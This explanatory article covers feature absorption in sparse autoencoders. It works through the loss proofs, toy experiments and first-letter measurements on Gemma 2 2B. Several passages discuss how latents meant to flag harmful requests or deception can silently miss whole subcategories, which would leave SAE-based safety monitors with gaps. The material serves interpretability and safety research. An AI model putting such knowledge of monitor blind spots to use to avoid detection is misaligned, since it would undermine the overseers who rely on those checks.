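# Feature absorption in sparse autoencoders and the gaps it leaves in harm and ethics features

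## What sparse autoencoder latents are and what feature absorption means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, using a large set of units called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as a particular bridge, an error in computer code or a request for help with a crime, so SAEs have become a standard tool for studying the internal activity of language models. Feature absorption is a flaw in which a latent that seems to represent a general idea fails to activate on some inputs where the idea is plainly present, because a latent for a more specific idea activates instead.

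Researchers first documented feature absorption on a spelling task, where it does little damage. It could do much more damage if the general concept were harm and a safety check relied on the latent for that concept.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds a long vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Much SAE work studies the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the attention and feed-forward blocks have added so far. Later blocks take their input from this sum, so it is a natural place to look for what the model represents about a token.

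An activation usually can't be understood by reading one number at a time, because most neurons don't stand for a single concept. Anthropic's post *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers in the vector. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to one direction. Projecting the activation onto that direction gives the strength of the concept on that token, and adding the direction to the activation pushes the model's output towards the concept. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that fails in some cases. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses one such case. In the small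 model GPT-2, the days of the week lie on a circle, so no single direction captures them.

Representing concepts as directions also suggests how a model could represent more concepts than its vectors have entries. A space of a few thousand dimensions has only a few thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis is that models use these nearly perpendicular directions, with some interference between them. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which two concepts share one number. The first concept adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so a positive value means the first is present and a negative value means the second is. The code fails only when both occur together, because they cancel to 0, the same value as when neither is present. If each concept appears independently with probability p, this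 happens with probability p², which is tiny for rare concepts.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can come to respond to several unrelated concepts even when there are enough dimensions.

### How an SAE takes an activation apart

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of many possible ones, a method that found the directions would turn an unreadable vector into a short list of concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) attempt to do this. Two papers brought them to wide attention for language models in the autumn of 2023: *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer model.

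An SAE consists of two equations. The encoder turns the activation a into a vector f with one entry per latent:

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$$

The decoder turns f back into an approximation of the activation:

$$\hat{a} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The W terms are matrices, the b terms are constant offsets, and σ is a function that sets small or negative values to zero. Each latent has an encoder direction, which is one row of the encoder matrix and determines when the latent fires and how strongly. It also has a decoder direction, which is one column of the decoder matrix and is added to the reconstruction when the latent fires. Absorption depends on the fact that these two directions can differ, so what a latent adds to the reconstruction may not quite correspond to the rule for when it fires.

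Training has two aims that pull against each other. The reconstruction should be accurate, and few latents should be active on any one token (the average number is called L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser code). There are three common ways to enforce the second aim:

- An L1 penalty adds the sum of all latent activations to the training loss, which pushes most of them to zero and also shrinks the ones that remain.
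- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and sets it to zero below that threshold.
- TopK keeps the k largest latent activations on each token and sets the rest to zero.

With the L1 version, training minimises

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where λ sets the price of activity and the decoder columns have length one. The numbers can get large. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On an average token fewer than 300 latents were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

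### What a label says about a latent

The SAE's loss contains no term for agreement with human concepts, so it helps to distinguish features from latents. A feature is a concept that the model represents. A latent is a unit of the SAE, which may or may not track a feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction because much earlier work used "feature" for both.

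People work out what a latent tracks by reading the inputs on which it fires most strongly. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 inputs for each latent they discuss, and the examples for one latent make it clear why it was labeled "Golden Gate Bridge". They also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well text on which a latent fired matched its label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match).

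All of this concerns precision, the share of a latent's firings that are correct. Recall is the share of true cases on which the latent fires, and it can't be measured from a list of firings alone. Suppose a test set holds 200 harmful requests and a latent fires on 50 prompts, 48 of them harmful. Its precision is 96% and its recall is 24%. Someone who read its top 20 examples would probably see 20 harmful requests and label the latent "harmful request".

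Coherent examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-example sets for the model's own coordinates and 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. Labels can also be too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet the label "stop" scores highly in automated evaluation. The unit could be considered a "stop" detector with poor recall or a good detector with the wrong label, depending on which concept one was looking for.

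Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tried to avoid this problem by not using labels. They motivate their test with a "harmful requests" latent, which one might hope fires on all harmful requests. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating snippets, had it write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many made the latent fire. They tested an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of their new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the missed texts they saw as indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% for real examples, so bad writing by GPT-4.1-mini does not explain the misses.

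Only about 6% of the latents that looked good had poor recall by this measure. But the test is probably lenient on absorption, because a latent that never fires on poisoning has no poisoning snippets among its examples, and a text generator imitating those examples will seldom produce one.

A stricter test requires labelled examples of the concept, usually to train a dense probe, which is a linear classifier on the model's full activations. If the probe detects the concept but the latent does not activate, the activations contained information that the latent did not capture. The probe does not show whether the model uses that information.

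### Splitting and absorption

Many concepts form hierarchies, in which the presence of a specific "child" feature implies a general "parent" feature. For example, text about algebra is also about mathematics, and a request for help poisoning someone is also a harmful request.

In feature splitting, an older observation that Chanin and colleagues credit to Bricken and colleagues, one general latent in a small SAE becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" latent, which may split into latents for commas, periods and question marks. Splitting need not be a problem. Chanin and colleagues found one SAE with separate latents for words beginning with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", and anyone looking for the letter can find both and use them together.

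In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to fire on some inputs where its concept is present, because a more specific latent carries the general direction there instead. The table illustrates the difference with an invented example, listing the latents that fire on each of three kinds of harmful request.

| Request about | General latent intact | After splitting | After absorption |
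|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | "harmful request" | "threat" | "harmful request" |
| Fraud | "harmful request" | "fraud" | "harmful request" |
| Poisoning | "harmful request" and "poison" | "poison" | "poison" only |

Someone looking for a "harmful request" latent won't find one if the feature has split into narrower latents. If absorption has occurred instead, they will find one, and its top examples will all be harmful. Only a test on poisoning requests would show that the latent doesn't fire on them.

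Absorption does not show up in the reconstruction either. On a poisoning request, the activation contains a harm direction plus a poison direction. Before absorption, the general "harmful request" latent and the "poison" latent both fire, and each writes its own direction. After absorption, the decoder direction of the "poison" latent contains both, so one active latent can replace two, which training for sparsity rewards. The "poison" latent is then the absorbing latent. The encoder direction of the "harmful request" latent has shifted so that poisoning no longer activates it. The language model has not changed, so its activation still contains the harm direction, and a dense probe could still find it.

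In partial absorption, the general latent still fires alongside the specific one, but more weakly than it should. An alarm that triggers only above a threshold could miss these cases, just as it misses cases where the general latent doesn't fire at all.

A missed case alone does not establish absorption, though. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption as occurring when some share of the child's inputs falls outside the set on which the parent latent fires. This definition doesn't require another latent to absorb the feature, so it would also count a parent latent that misses inputs for an unrelated reason. Such misses do seem to occur. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examines latents that stop firing when a prompt becomes more specific, such as when an adjective is added, and considers absorption as the cause. If absorption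 were the main cause, Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce it, should lose latents at a clearly different rate from other SAEs, but the trends were broadly the same across types.

*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean that an SAE devotes its capacity to a shared family direction such as fruit and neglects the separate latents for apple, banana and pear. In the original sense, the gaps would be in the general latent for fruit, so absorption rates from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

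### Where the term comes from and why it concerns harm

Chanin and colleagues coined the term "feature absorption" as part of LASR Labs, a research programme in London. They posted the first version of their paper on 22 September 2024, and *A is for Absorption* was an oral presentation at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They studied spelling because anyone can check which tokens start with S, but their concern was with safety applications. They argued that these require confidence that a latent fully tracks a behaviour such as bias or deception, and that absorption suggests latents may be inherently unreliable classifiers. There is no equally clear way to check for deception, so gaps would be much harder to notice.

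Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to deception, power-seeking, bias and dangerous content, and manipulating them changed the model's output. They warned against reading too much into these latents, since knowing about lies is different from telling them. If a latent's strongest examples suggest harm in general, one could raise an alarm whenever it fires, or turn it up or down to change how the model behaves. The alarm works only if the latent fires on nearly every kind of harmful request, and the edit works only if the SAE has not placed much of the harm direction in other latents. Absorption puts both conditions in doubt, so it is unclear whether a single broad harm latent can serve either purpose.

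## Why training for sparsity stops a general latent from firing

Chanin and Wilken-Smith argue that absorption lowers the loss that training minimises, so a longer run or a better optimiser may not remove it. They prove that it lowers the loss in the smallest possible case, one parent feature and one child, using little more than dot products.

### The proof for one parent and one child

The parent feature f₁ and the child feature f₂ are directions of length one at right angles to each other, so f₁·f₁ = f₂·f₂ = 1 and f₁·f₂ = 0. The activation h is the sum of whichever features are present. The child never appears without its parent, so there are three kinds of input: both features (probability p₁₁), the parent alone (p₁₀) and neither (p₀₀).

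The SAE has one latent for each feature. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent feature the child latent has absorbed.

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child latent | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

At δ = 0, each latent detects and reconstructs its own feature, as desired. Absorption increases with δ and is complete at δ = 1. As δ rises, the parent latent's encoder gains a negative component along the child feature's direction, so the parent latent activates less when the child feature is present. The child latent's decoder gains a matching component along the parent feature's direction.

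A latent's activation is the dot product of its encoder direction with h, or zero if that is negative. When the parent feature appears alone, h = f₁. The parent latent then has activation (f₁ − δf₂)·f₁ = 1, the child latent has activation 0, and the reconstruction, f₁, is exact.

When both features are present, h = f₁ + f₂. The parent latent now fires at (f₁ − δf₂)·(f₁ + f₂) = 1 − δ and the child latent fires at 1. The reconstruction is

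$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

This reconstruction is also exact, because the child latent adds back the δf₁ that the parent latent no longer contributes. When neither feature is present, both latents and the reconstruction are zero.

The reconstruction error is therefore zero whatever δ is, and only the sparsity penalty distinguishes one value from another. The latent activations sum to 2 − δ when both features are present and to 1 when the parent is alone, so the average L1 cost is

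$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

The loss falls at a rate of p₁₁ as δ rises. If the child ever appears, the loss is therefore lowest at δ = 1, where the parent latent does not fire on any input that contains the child.

### The same calculation for a harm latent

Suppose, for illustration, that 8% of inputs contain a harmful request unrelated to poisoning, 2% contain a request about poisoning, and the other 90% are harmless. The parent latent tracks harm and the child latent tracks poisoning.

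Without absorption, the sparsity penalty is 0.02 × 2 + 0.08 = 0.12. Complete absorption reduces it by one sixth, to 0.02 × 1 + 0.08 = 0.10. The harm latent now fires on only 8% of inputs, although 10% are harmful, so its recall falls from 100% to 80%. Its precision stays at 100% because it still fires only on harmful inputs. The last column of the table adds an alarm that goes off only when the harm latent reaches 0.6.

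| δ | Cost | Harm latent's activation on poisoning | Recall, counting any firing | Recall of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 100% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

The same thing can happen with several children at once. If fraud, threats and hacking each made up another 2% of inputs, without overlap, and each had its own latent, absorbing those as well would leave the harm latent firing on only the remaining 2%. Its recall would be 20%, though its precision would still be perfect. The reduction in the L1 penalty from absorbing each child equals the share of inputs on which it appears, so absorbing the common kinds of harm saves the most. The harm latent is therefore at least as likely to miss common harmful requests as rare ones, provided the SAE has latents for the common ones.

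An L1 penalty falls with every increase in δ, but a penalty on the number of active latents falls only when δ reaches 1. The harm latent fires at 1 − δ on poisoning requests, so at δ = 0.9 it still fires at 0.1, and two latents are active, just as at δ = 0. With JumpReLU, the count can drop slightly earlier. A latent with a threshold of 0.2 stops firing once 1 − δ falls below 0.2, which causes a squared reconstruction error of at most 0.04.

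The saving is smaller in many real SAEs than in the proof. The child latent's decoder direction, f₂ + δf₁, has length √(1 + δ²), but SAEs trained with L1 commonly hold every decoder column at length one. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the activations. With columns of length one, the child latent must fire at √(1 + δ²) to write the same vector. The L1 penalty on a poisoning request then falls from 2 to about 1.41, and the total in the example falls from 0.12 to about 0.108. The total still falls as δ increases, so training still favors absorption.

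### Whether training finds the absorbed solution

Chanin and Wilken-Smith trained small SAEs on artificial activations with known true features to test whether training arrives at the weights chosen in the proof. Their basic setting has four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, each with strength 1 whenever it is present. Feature 0 appears on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million activations, using an L1 penalty.

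When the four features fired independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. The researchers then made a single change, letting feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, still on 5% of inputs overall. After training, feature 0's latent still had the right decoder direction, but it no longer fired when feature 1 was present. The decoder direction of feature 1's latent had become a mixture of features 0 and 1. The SAE recovered features 2 and 3 as cleanly as before. Since feature 1 is present a fifth of the time that feature 0 fires, feature 0's latent has 80% recall, as in the harm example.

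This is good evidence that the hierarchy itself causes the absorption. The SAE had enough latents to give each feature its own. The four feature directions fit easily into 50 dimensions, so there was no superposition. Each feature also appeared exactly as often as before.

The same thing happens without an L1 penalty. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that keeps the strongest activations across a batch of inputs, so k is the average number of latents per input and some inputs can use more than others. Chanin and Wilken-Smith trained a BatchTopK SAE on data with 12 features and set k to 2. Ten of the features fired independently, each on 15% of inputs. The other two were a parent, which fired on 40% of inputs, and a child, which fired on 60% of the parent's inputs.

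These probabilities add up to an average of 10 × 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 2.14 features per input, slightly more than the budget of 2. If the child latent absorbs the parent, the average number of latents needed drops to 1.90, which is within the budget. The trained SAE showed a clear absorption pattern. With a fixed budget, absorption frees a slot that another latent can use to reduce the reconstruction error.

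Small increases in δ don't lower the number of active latents, so it may be unclear how training reaches absorption. One plausible explanation is that the parent latent sometimes fails to fire when both features are present. The reconstruction then lacks the parent direction, and training can reduce the error by adding some of that direction to the decoder of the child latent, which did fire.

These toy examples contain a single two-level hierarchy. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides larger artificial datasets whose features form many trees, in which golden retriever might sit under dog, and dog under animal. Researchers can also adjust the correlations between features.

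### How partial absorption arises

In the basic experiment every feature has a fixed strength, which is unrealistic. Chanin and Wilken-Smith next let the parent feature's strength vary, with a variance of 0.1, and kept everything else the same. The parent latent no longer switched off completely whenever the child feature was present. The table gives four of their sample inputs.

| True strength of parent | True strength of child | Parent latent | Child latent |
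|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

An absorbing latent writes the parent and child features in a fixed ratio, so it cannot match a parent feature whose strength varies between inputs. The parent latent makes up the difference, but it can only add, because activations can't be negative. If the child latent wrote the parent feature at its full typical strength, the reconstruction would overshoot on every input where the parent feature was weaker than usual, with no latent to subtract the excess. Training therefore favors a child latent that writes less than the typical strength and a parent latent that supplies the rest.

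The figures fit the proof with δ at about 0.78. The parent latent's activation is the parent's true strength minus 0.78, which gives 0.22 and 0.12, and the latent doesn't fire when the strength is below 0.78. The child latent's activation of 1.27 equals √(1 + 0.78²), as expected for a decoder column of length one.

A partly absorbed latent is therefore a poor measure of how strongly its concept is present. When the parent's strength fell from 1.00 to 0.90, the latent's activation nearly halved. If a harm latent behaved this way, a poisoning request with as much "harm" in its activation as any other request would activate the latent at about a fifth of the usual level. A poisoning request with slightly less "harm" might not activate it at all.

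Exceptions to the hierarchy also lead to partial absorption. In another run, 5% of the child's appearances came without the parent. When both features were present, the parent latent fired at 0.67, compared with 1.00 for the parent alone, so δ was about 0.33. With the weights from the proof, the autoencoder reconstructs a child on its own as f₂ + δf₁, which wrongly includes part of the parent and gives a squared error of δ². This error limits absorption, but it grows with the square of δ while the reduction in the L1 penalty grows in proportion to δ, so a small amount of absorption still lowers the total loss.

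Real concepts probably resemble this case more than the strict one. Poison turns up in first-aid advice and detective novels as well as in harmful requests, so a latent for the topic of poison would often fire on harmless text. The experiment suggests that a few exceptions weaken absorption but don't eliminate it.

Absorption does seem to stop when there are enough exceptions. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) trained an SAE on two features that were merely correlated. The second fired on 20% of inputs that contained the first and on 10% of those that did not, so about 40% of its appearances came with the first feature. An SAE with a latent for each feature recovered both correctly. Absorption presumably sets in somewhere between 40% and 95%, and the exact point probably depends on the strength of the penalty.

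### What the proof assumes, and what happens without those assumptions

The proof assumes that features have unit length, fixed strength and right angles between them, and it omits the bias terms that real SAEs have. The right angles are the least realistic of these assumptions, given superposition. The proof also considers only the family of weights described by δ. It shows that δ = 1 gives the lowest loss within that family, but a quite different set of weights might give a lower loss.

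Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, drops most of these assumptions. The paper studies dictionary learning, the general problem of writing data as sparse sums of learned directions, with an L1 penalty and decoder columns of length one. It derives conditions that every optimal solution must meet for any data. These conditions imply that no latent in an optimal solution fires only while some other latent is firing. A "labrador" latent that fires only alongside a "dog" latent breaks this rule at any nonzero angle between their directions.

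A short calculation shows why the angle doesn't help. Let z₁ and z₂ be the activations of the parent and child latents, and let d₁ and d₂ be their decoder directions, with an angle θ between them. For any small number ε,

$$z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 = (z_1 - \varepsilon z_2)\,d_1 + z_2\,(d_2 + \varepsilon d_1)$$

Both sides are the same vector, so the reconstruction does not change. On the right, the parent latent fires less, by εz₂. The child's decoder direction is longer by roughly ε cos θ, so after it is rescaled to length one, the child latent must fire more, by about εz₂ cos θ. Total activation therefore falls by about εz₂(1 − cos θ), which is positive for any angle above zero. This is the same as the δ step, but without requiring the two directions to be at right angles. It works because the parent latent is active whenever the child latent is, so there is always some parent activity to remove.

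Another of Dorrell's arguments removes the restriction to one family of weights. If decoder columns have length one, the activations that rebuild a vector must add up to at least the vector's length, because no path is shorter than the straight line. The vector f₁ + f₂ has length √2, or about 1.41, and the activations under complete absorption add up to exactly that. No weights that reconstruct the inputs perfectly can therefore have a lower L1 penalty. Dorrell extends the argument to show that, given enough latents, the L1 objective has an optimal solution with a separate latent for every data point.

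On this account, absorption is a form of splitting that keeps a general latent for the leftover cases, something like "a dog, but none of the breeds that have their own latent". In both absorption and ordinary splitting, the resulting latents never fire together.

Dorrell also tested the rule on a real SAE for GPT-2 small. The 3,700 latents that fired often enough to test form about 14 million ordered pairs, and none of these pairs broke the rule on the kind of web text used for training. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and they tended to be hierarchical. For example, a latent for French loan words was active throughout French text, including every time a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" fired. So strict hierarchies were absent on text like the SAE's training data, but not on all text. This is what we would expect if training had removed them,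 though the test can't show which of them GPT-2 itself represents. Dorrell also notes that the theory's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that they ignore the encoder, which in a real SAE may be too simple to reach the optimum.

An SAE too small to have a latent for the child can have a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call feature hedging. In their toy setting with a parent, a child and a single latent, the latent's encoder and decoder both mixed the parent with about a quarter as much of the child. Minimizing reconstruction error causes this, because a blend reconstructs inputs with and without the child better on average than the parent direction alone. A stronger L1 penalty did not remove it. A narrow SAE would thus have a "harm" latent tilted towards the kinds of harm that are common in the training data, instead of the gaps that absorption would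 leave in a wide SAE's harm latent.

### Is absorption a trap or the goal of training?

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, based on where training can get stuck. Their loss measures only reconstruction error, and sparsity comes from the activation function. They look for partial minima, which are points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the loss. They prove that many such points exist in which a single latent covers several features, and that these points have a higher loss than a correct solution.

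Tang and colleagues illustrate absorption with a latent that responds to four breeds of dog. They gradually shrink its encoder direction until the breed that activates it most weakly, say the Border Collie, falls below the firing threshold, and then add a new latent for Border Collies. They argue from this construction that wherever an SAE can have a latent for all the breeds, it can also have one that misses a breed, and they connect such patterns to the partial minima.

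Tang and colleagues describe absorption as a partial minimum where training gets stuck, which a better optimiser might escape. Chanin and Wilken-Smith argue that the objective rewards absorption, in which case a better optimiser will produce more of it. Their account seems more convincing for a case like poisoning. Tang and colleagues simplify their loss by assuming that features are independent and so rare that two hardly ever appear together. This leaves out the inputs that Chanin and Wilken-Smith's proof depends on, where a harm direction and a poison direction add up. Tang and colleagues list both assumptions among their limitations, and they do not show that training ends up at the partial minima they describe.

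### The HiPACE phase boundary

*HiPACE* (September 2026) gives a formula for when absorption results in a lower loss, but it uses "absorption" differently, to mean that a shared parent direction replaces the children.

The model is a family of related concepts. Each child has the direction v + αr, where v is the direction the whole family shares, r is the child's own direction and α sets how distinctive the children are. Suppose k children are present at once, and each active latent costs λ, however strongly it fires. An SAE with one latent per child reconstructs the input exactly and pays λk. An SAE with only a latent for v pays λ once but loses what is distinctive about each child, for a squared error of α²k. The shared latent is at least as cheap when α²k + λ ≤ λk, or

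$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The threshold is 2α² with two children present and 1.25α² with five. There is no threshold with only one child present, because one latent is needed either way and the child's own latent is more accurate.

On artificial data, the switch came within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings, but this check compared the two strategies' losses directly, so it mainly confirms the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs are a harder test, and their crossover was within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from a real language model, Pythia-160m, is more mixed. The preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, where the theory required −0.6 or lower. The researchers then developed another measure, based on decoder directions, and fixed its definition before testing it on new word families, where it gave −0.605 at one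 layer and −0.914 at another.

Stronger pressure for sparsity favours the parent latent in this model, but in Chanin and Wilken-Smith's model it stops the parent latent from firing on some inputs. The two results don't conflict, because they compare different alternatives. The "one latent per child" option in *HiPACE* already has the parent direction inside every child latent, which is much like what complete absorption or splitting produces. *HiPACE* distinguishes three notions of absorption and states that its theorem does not predict the one Chanin and Wilken-Smith measured. The formula therefore can't be used to work out when a harm latent would stop firing on poisoning.

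### Whether very large SAEs get the parent back

Most of this theory suggests that adding latents makes absorption worse, because each new specific latent could absorb the general one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and prove that, under certain conditions on the data, an SAE allowed K active latents recovers the most common features first and recovers more features as it grows. They extend this result to hierarchies. A parent feature that disappears when an SAE grows from small to medium should therefore return once the SAE is large enough.

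They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. For hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, the SAEs recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes. In some cases, parent recovery fell and then rose, as the theory predicts.

The disagreement with Chanin and Wilken-Smith stems largely from how the objective treats latent activity. Peng and colleagues cap the number of active latents and don't penalize activity below the cap, so silencing the parent latent gains nothing if the cap leaves room for every feature in the input. An L1 penalty applies to all activity, so silencing the parent always reduces the penalty. The BatchTopK toy model had a cap of 2 for an average of 2.14 features, which is just tight enough for absorption to help. Nobody knows the true number of features per token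 in a real language model, so it is hard to tell whether a given SAE's cap leaves enough room. Peng and colleagues find in simulations that the choice of cap matters, though it need not be exact.

Their definition of recovery also allows gaps. A latent recovers a feature if its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, exceeds a chosen threshold. The fully absorbed harm latent in the example above has perfect precision and 80% recall, so its F1 score is 0.89. With a threshold of 0.85, it would count as recovering the harm feature even though it misses every poisoning request.

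## How absorption is measured and how much has been found

Outside toy experiments, nobody has a list of the true features, so measuring absorption in a language model requires a concept whose presence people can check in every input.

### Why researchers test on spelling

Chanin and Wilken-Smith measured absorption using the first letter of a token because they knew the correct label for every token in the vocabulary. Harm is much harder to label because people can disagree about whether a question about picking locks is harmful. Spelling also provides strict hierarchies. The token "short" always starts with S, so a feature for "short" is a child of the "starts with S" feature.

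Researchers can also ask the model to name the letter, to test whether it uses the information a latent carries. Chanin and Wilken-Smith gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They recorded the activation at the new word and trained a dense probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, keeping the rest for testing. They compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for this model, using the SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

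For each letter, usually one latent, or at most a few, stood out as closely aligned with the probe, but these latents did not classify letters as well as the probes did in any SAE. They had high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. Absorption would explain the low recall, but so would other faults, so Chanin and Wilken-Smith looked at individual tokens that the latents missed.

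### The "starts with S" latent and the word "short"

In the layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. In a prompt with several S words, it fired on all of them except "short", even though the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which activates most strongly on variants of that word such as "SHORT", fired on "short" instead.

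The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. (Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it added about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 normally would.

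To test whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and Wilken-Smith ablated one latent at a time (set it to zero) on the "short" token. They measured how much this reduced the difference between the model's score for the letter S and its average score for the other 25 letters. Ablating latent 1085 reduced the difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent reduced it by well under 0.5.

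This result could still have come from some other part of latent 1085, such as the meaning of "short". A second ablation removed only the part of the latent outside the probe's direction, leaving the S component intact. This had no significant effect, so the model was relying on the S component.

### The original absorption rate

Chanin and Wilken-Smith turned this case study into a procedure that runs automatically for each letter:

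1. Find the main latents for the letter. They use a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that has access to only k latents. It starts with the single best latent, and a further latent counts as a main latent only if adding it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. If an SAE has separate latents for "l" and "L", both count, so ordinary splitting does not register as absorption.
2. Collect the test tokens on which every main latent is silent but the dense probe gives the right letter. If there are more than 200, take a random 200.
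3. On each of these tokens, estimate the effect of ablating each active latent. They use integrated gradients, an approximation that avoids running a separate ablation for every latent.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds that of the next latent by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classified correctly.

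Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 tokens that start with S. The main latents fail to activate on 150 of them, and 60 of those pass both tests in step 4. The absorption rate is 6%, although the main latents miss 15% of the tokens. The other 90 misses might have a different cause, or they might be cases of absorption that the tests are too strict to detect.

Chanin and Wilken-Smith set the thresholds after inspecting examples by hand, and they report that the exact values matter little. Most of the absorbing latents they found had a cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, so any cutoff between 0 and 0.05 should give similar results. They also expect any threshold from 0.5 to 3.0 to work for the lead over the next latent.

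The procedure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Around layer 18, the model's attention copies the letter from the word's token to the final token, where the model produces its answer. Ablating a latent on the word's token after that has almost no effect on the answer, so the procedure would find no absorption however much there was. Chanin and Wilken-Smith nonetheless think absorption continues in the later layers.

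### How width and L0 change the rate

Chanin and Wilken-Smith found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. These included hundreds of public SAEs and some they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with lower L0, with no clear pattern by layer.

L0 has a large effect on the absorption rate. Jakub Dvořák, in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (2026), repeated the first-letter test on Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 latents at layer 12. The rate was 12.7% at an L0 of 22 and 1.0% at an L0 of 445.

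*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* shows what happens to the letter latent itself, using tests of 36 SAEs at layer 12 of the same model on 168,964 tokens. The table gives its averages across letters for four TopK SAEs. A "narrower latent" is any latent, other than the main latents, with at least half of its tokens in the letter.

| Latents | L0 | Letter's tokens on which only a narrower latent fires | Chance that the main latent fires when a narrower one does | Precision of the main latent |
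|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40 | 2% | 65% | 58% |
| 65,000 | 40 | 35% | 41% | 80% |
| 65,000 | 160 | 4% | 91% | 42% |
| 65,000 | 640 | 0% | 99% | 16% |

At the same L0, increasing the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000 raised the first measure from 2% to 35%. This fits most of the theory, but it doesn't rule out the recovery that Peng and colleagues predict for large enough SAEs.

Raising L0 removed the gaps but greatly reduced precision. At an L0 of 640, the main latent for a letter fired on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters, so it no longer detected any one letter specifically. A developer who wants a latent for one broad concept might therefore find no L0 that gives both good precision and good recall.

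A low absorption rate can also be misleading. In the study's ReLU SAEs, trained with an L1 penalty, the rate never exceeded 7.8%, but in those with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's tokens. Most of these misses did not count as absorption because the SAEs had no proper latent for the letter and no other latent carried the letter's direction on the missed tokens.

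### What SAEBench changed

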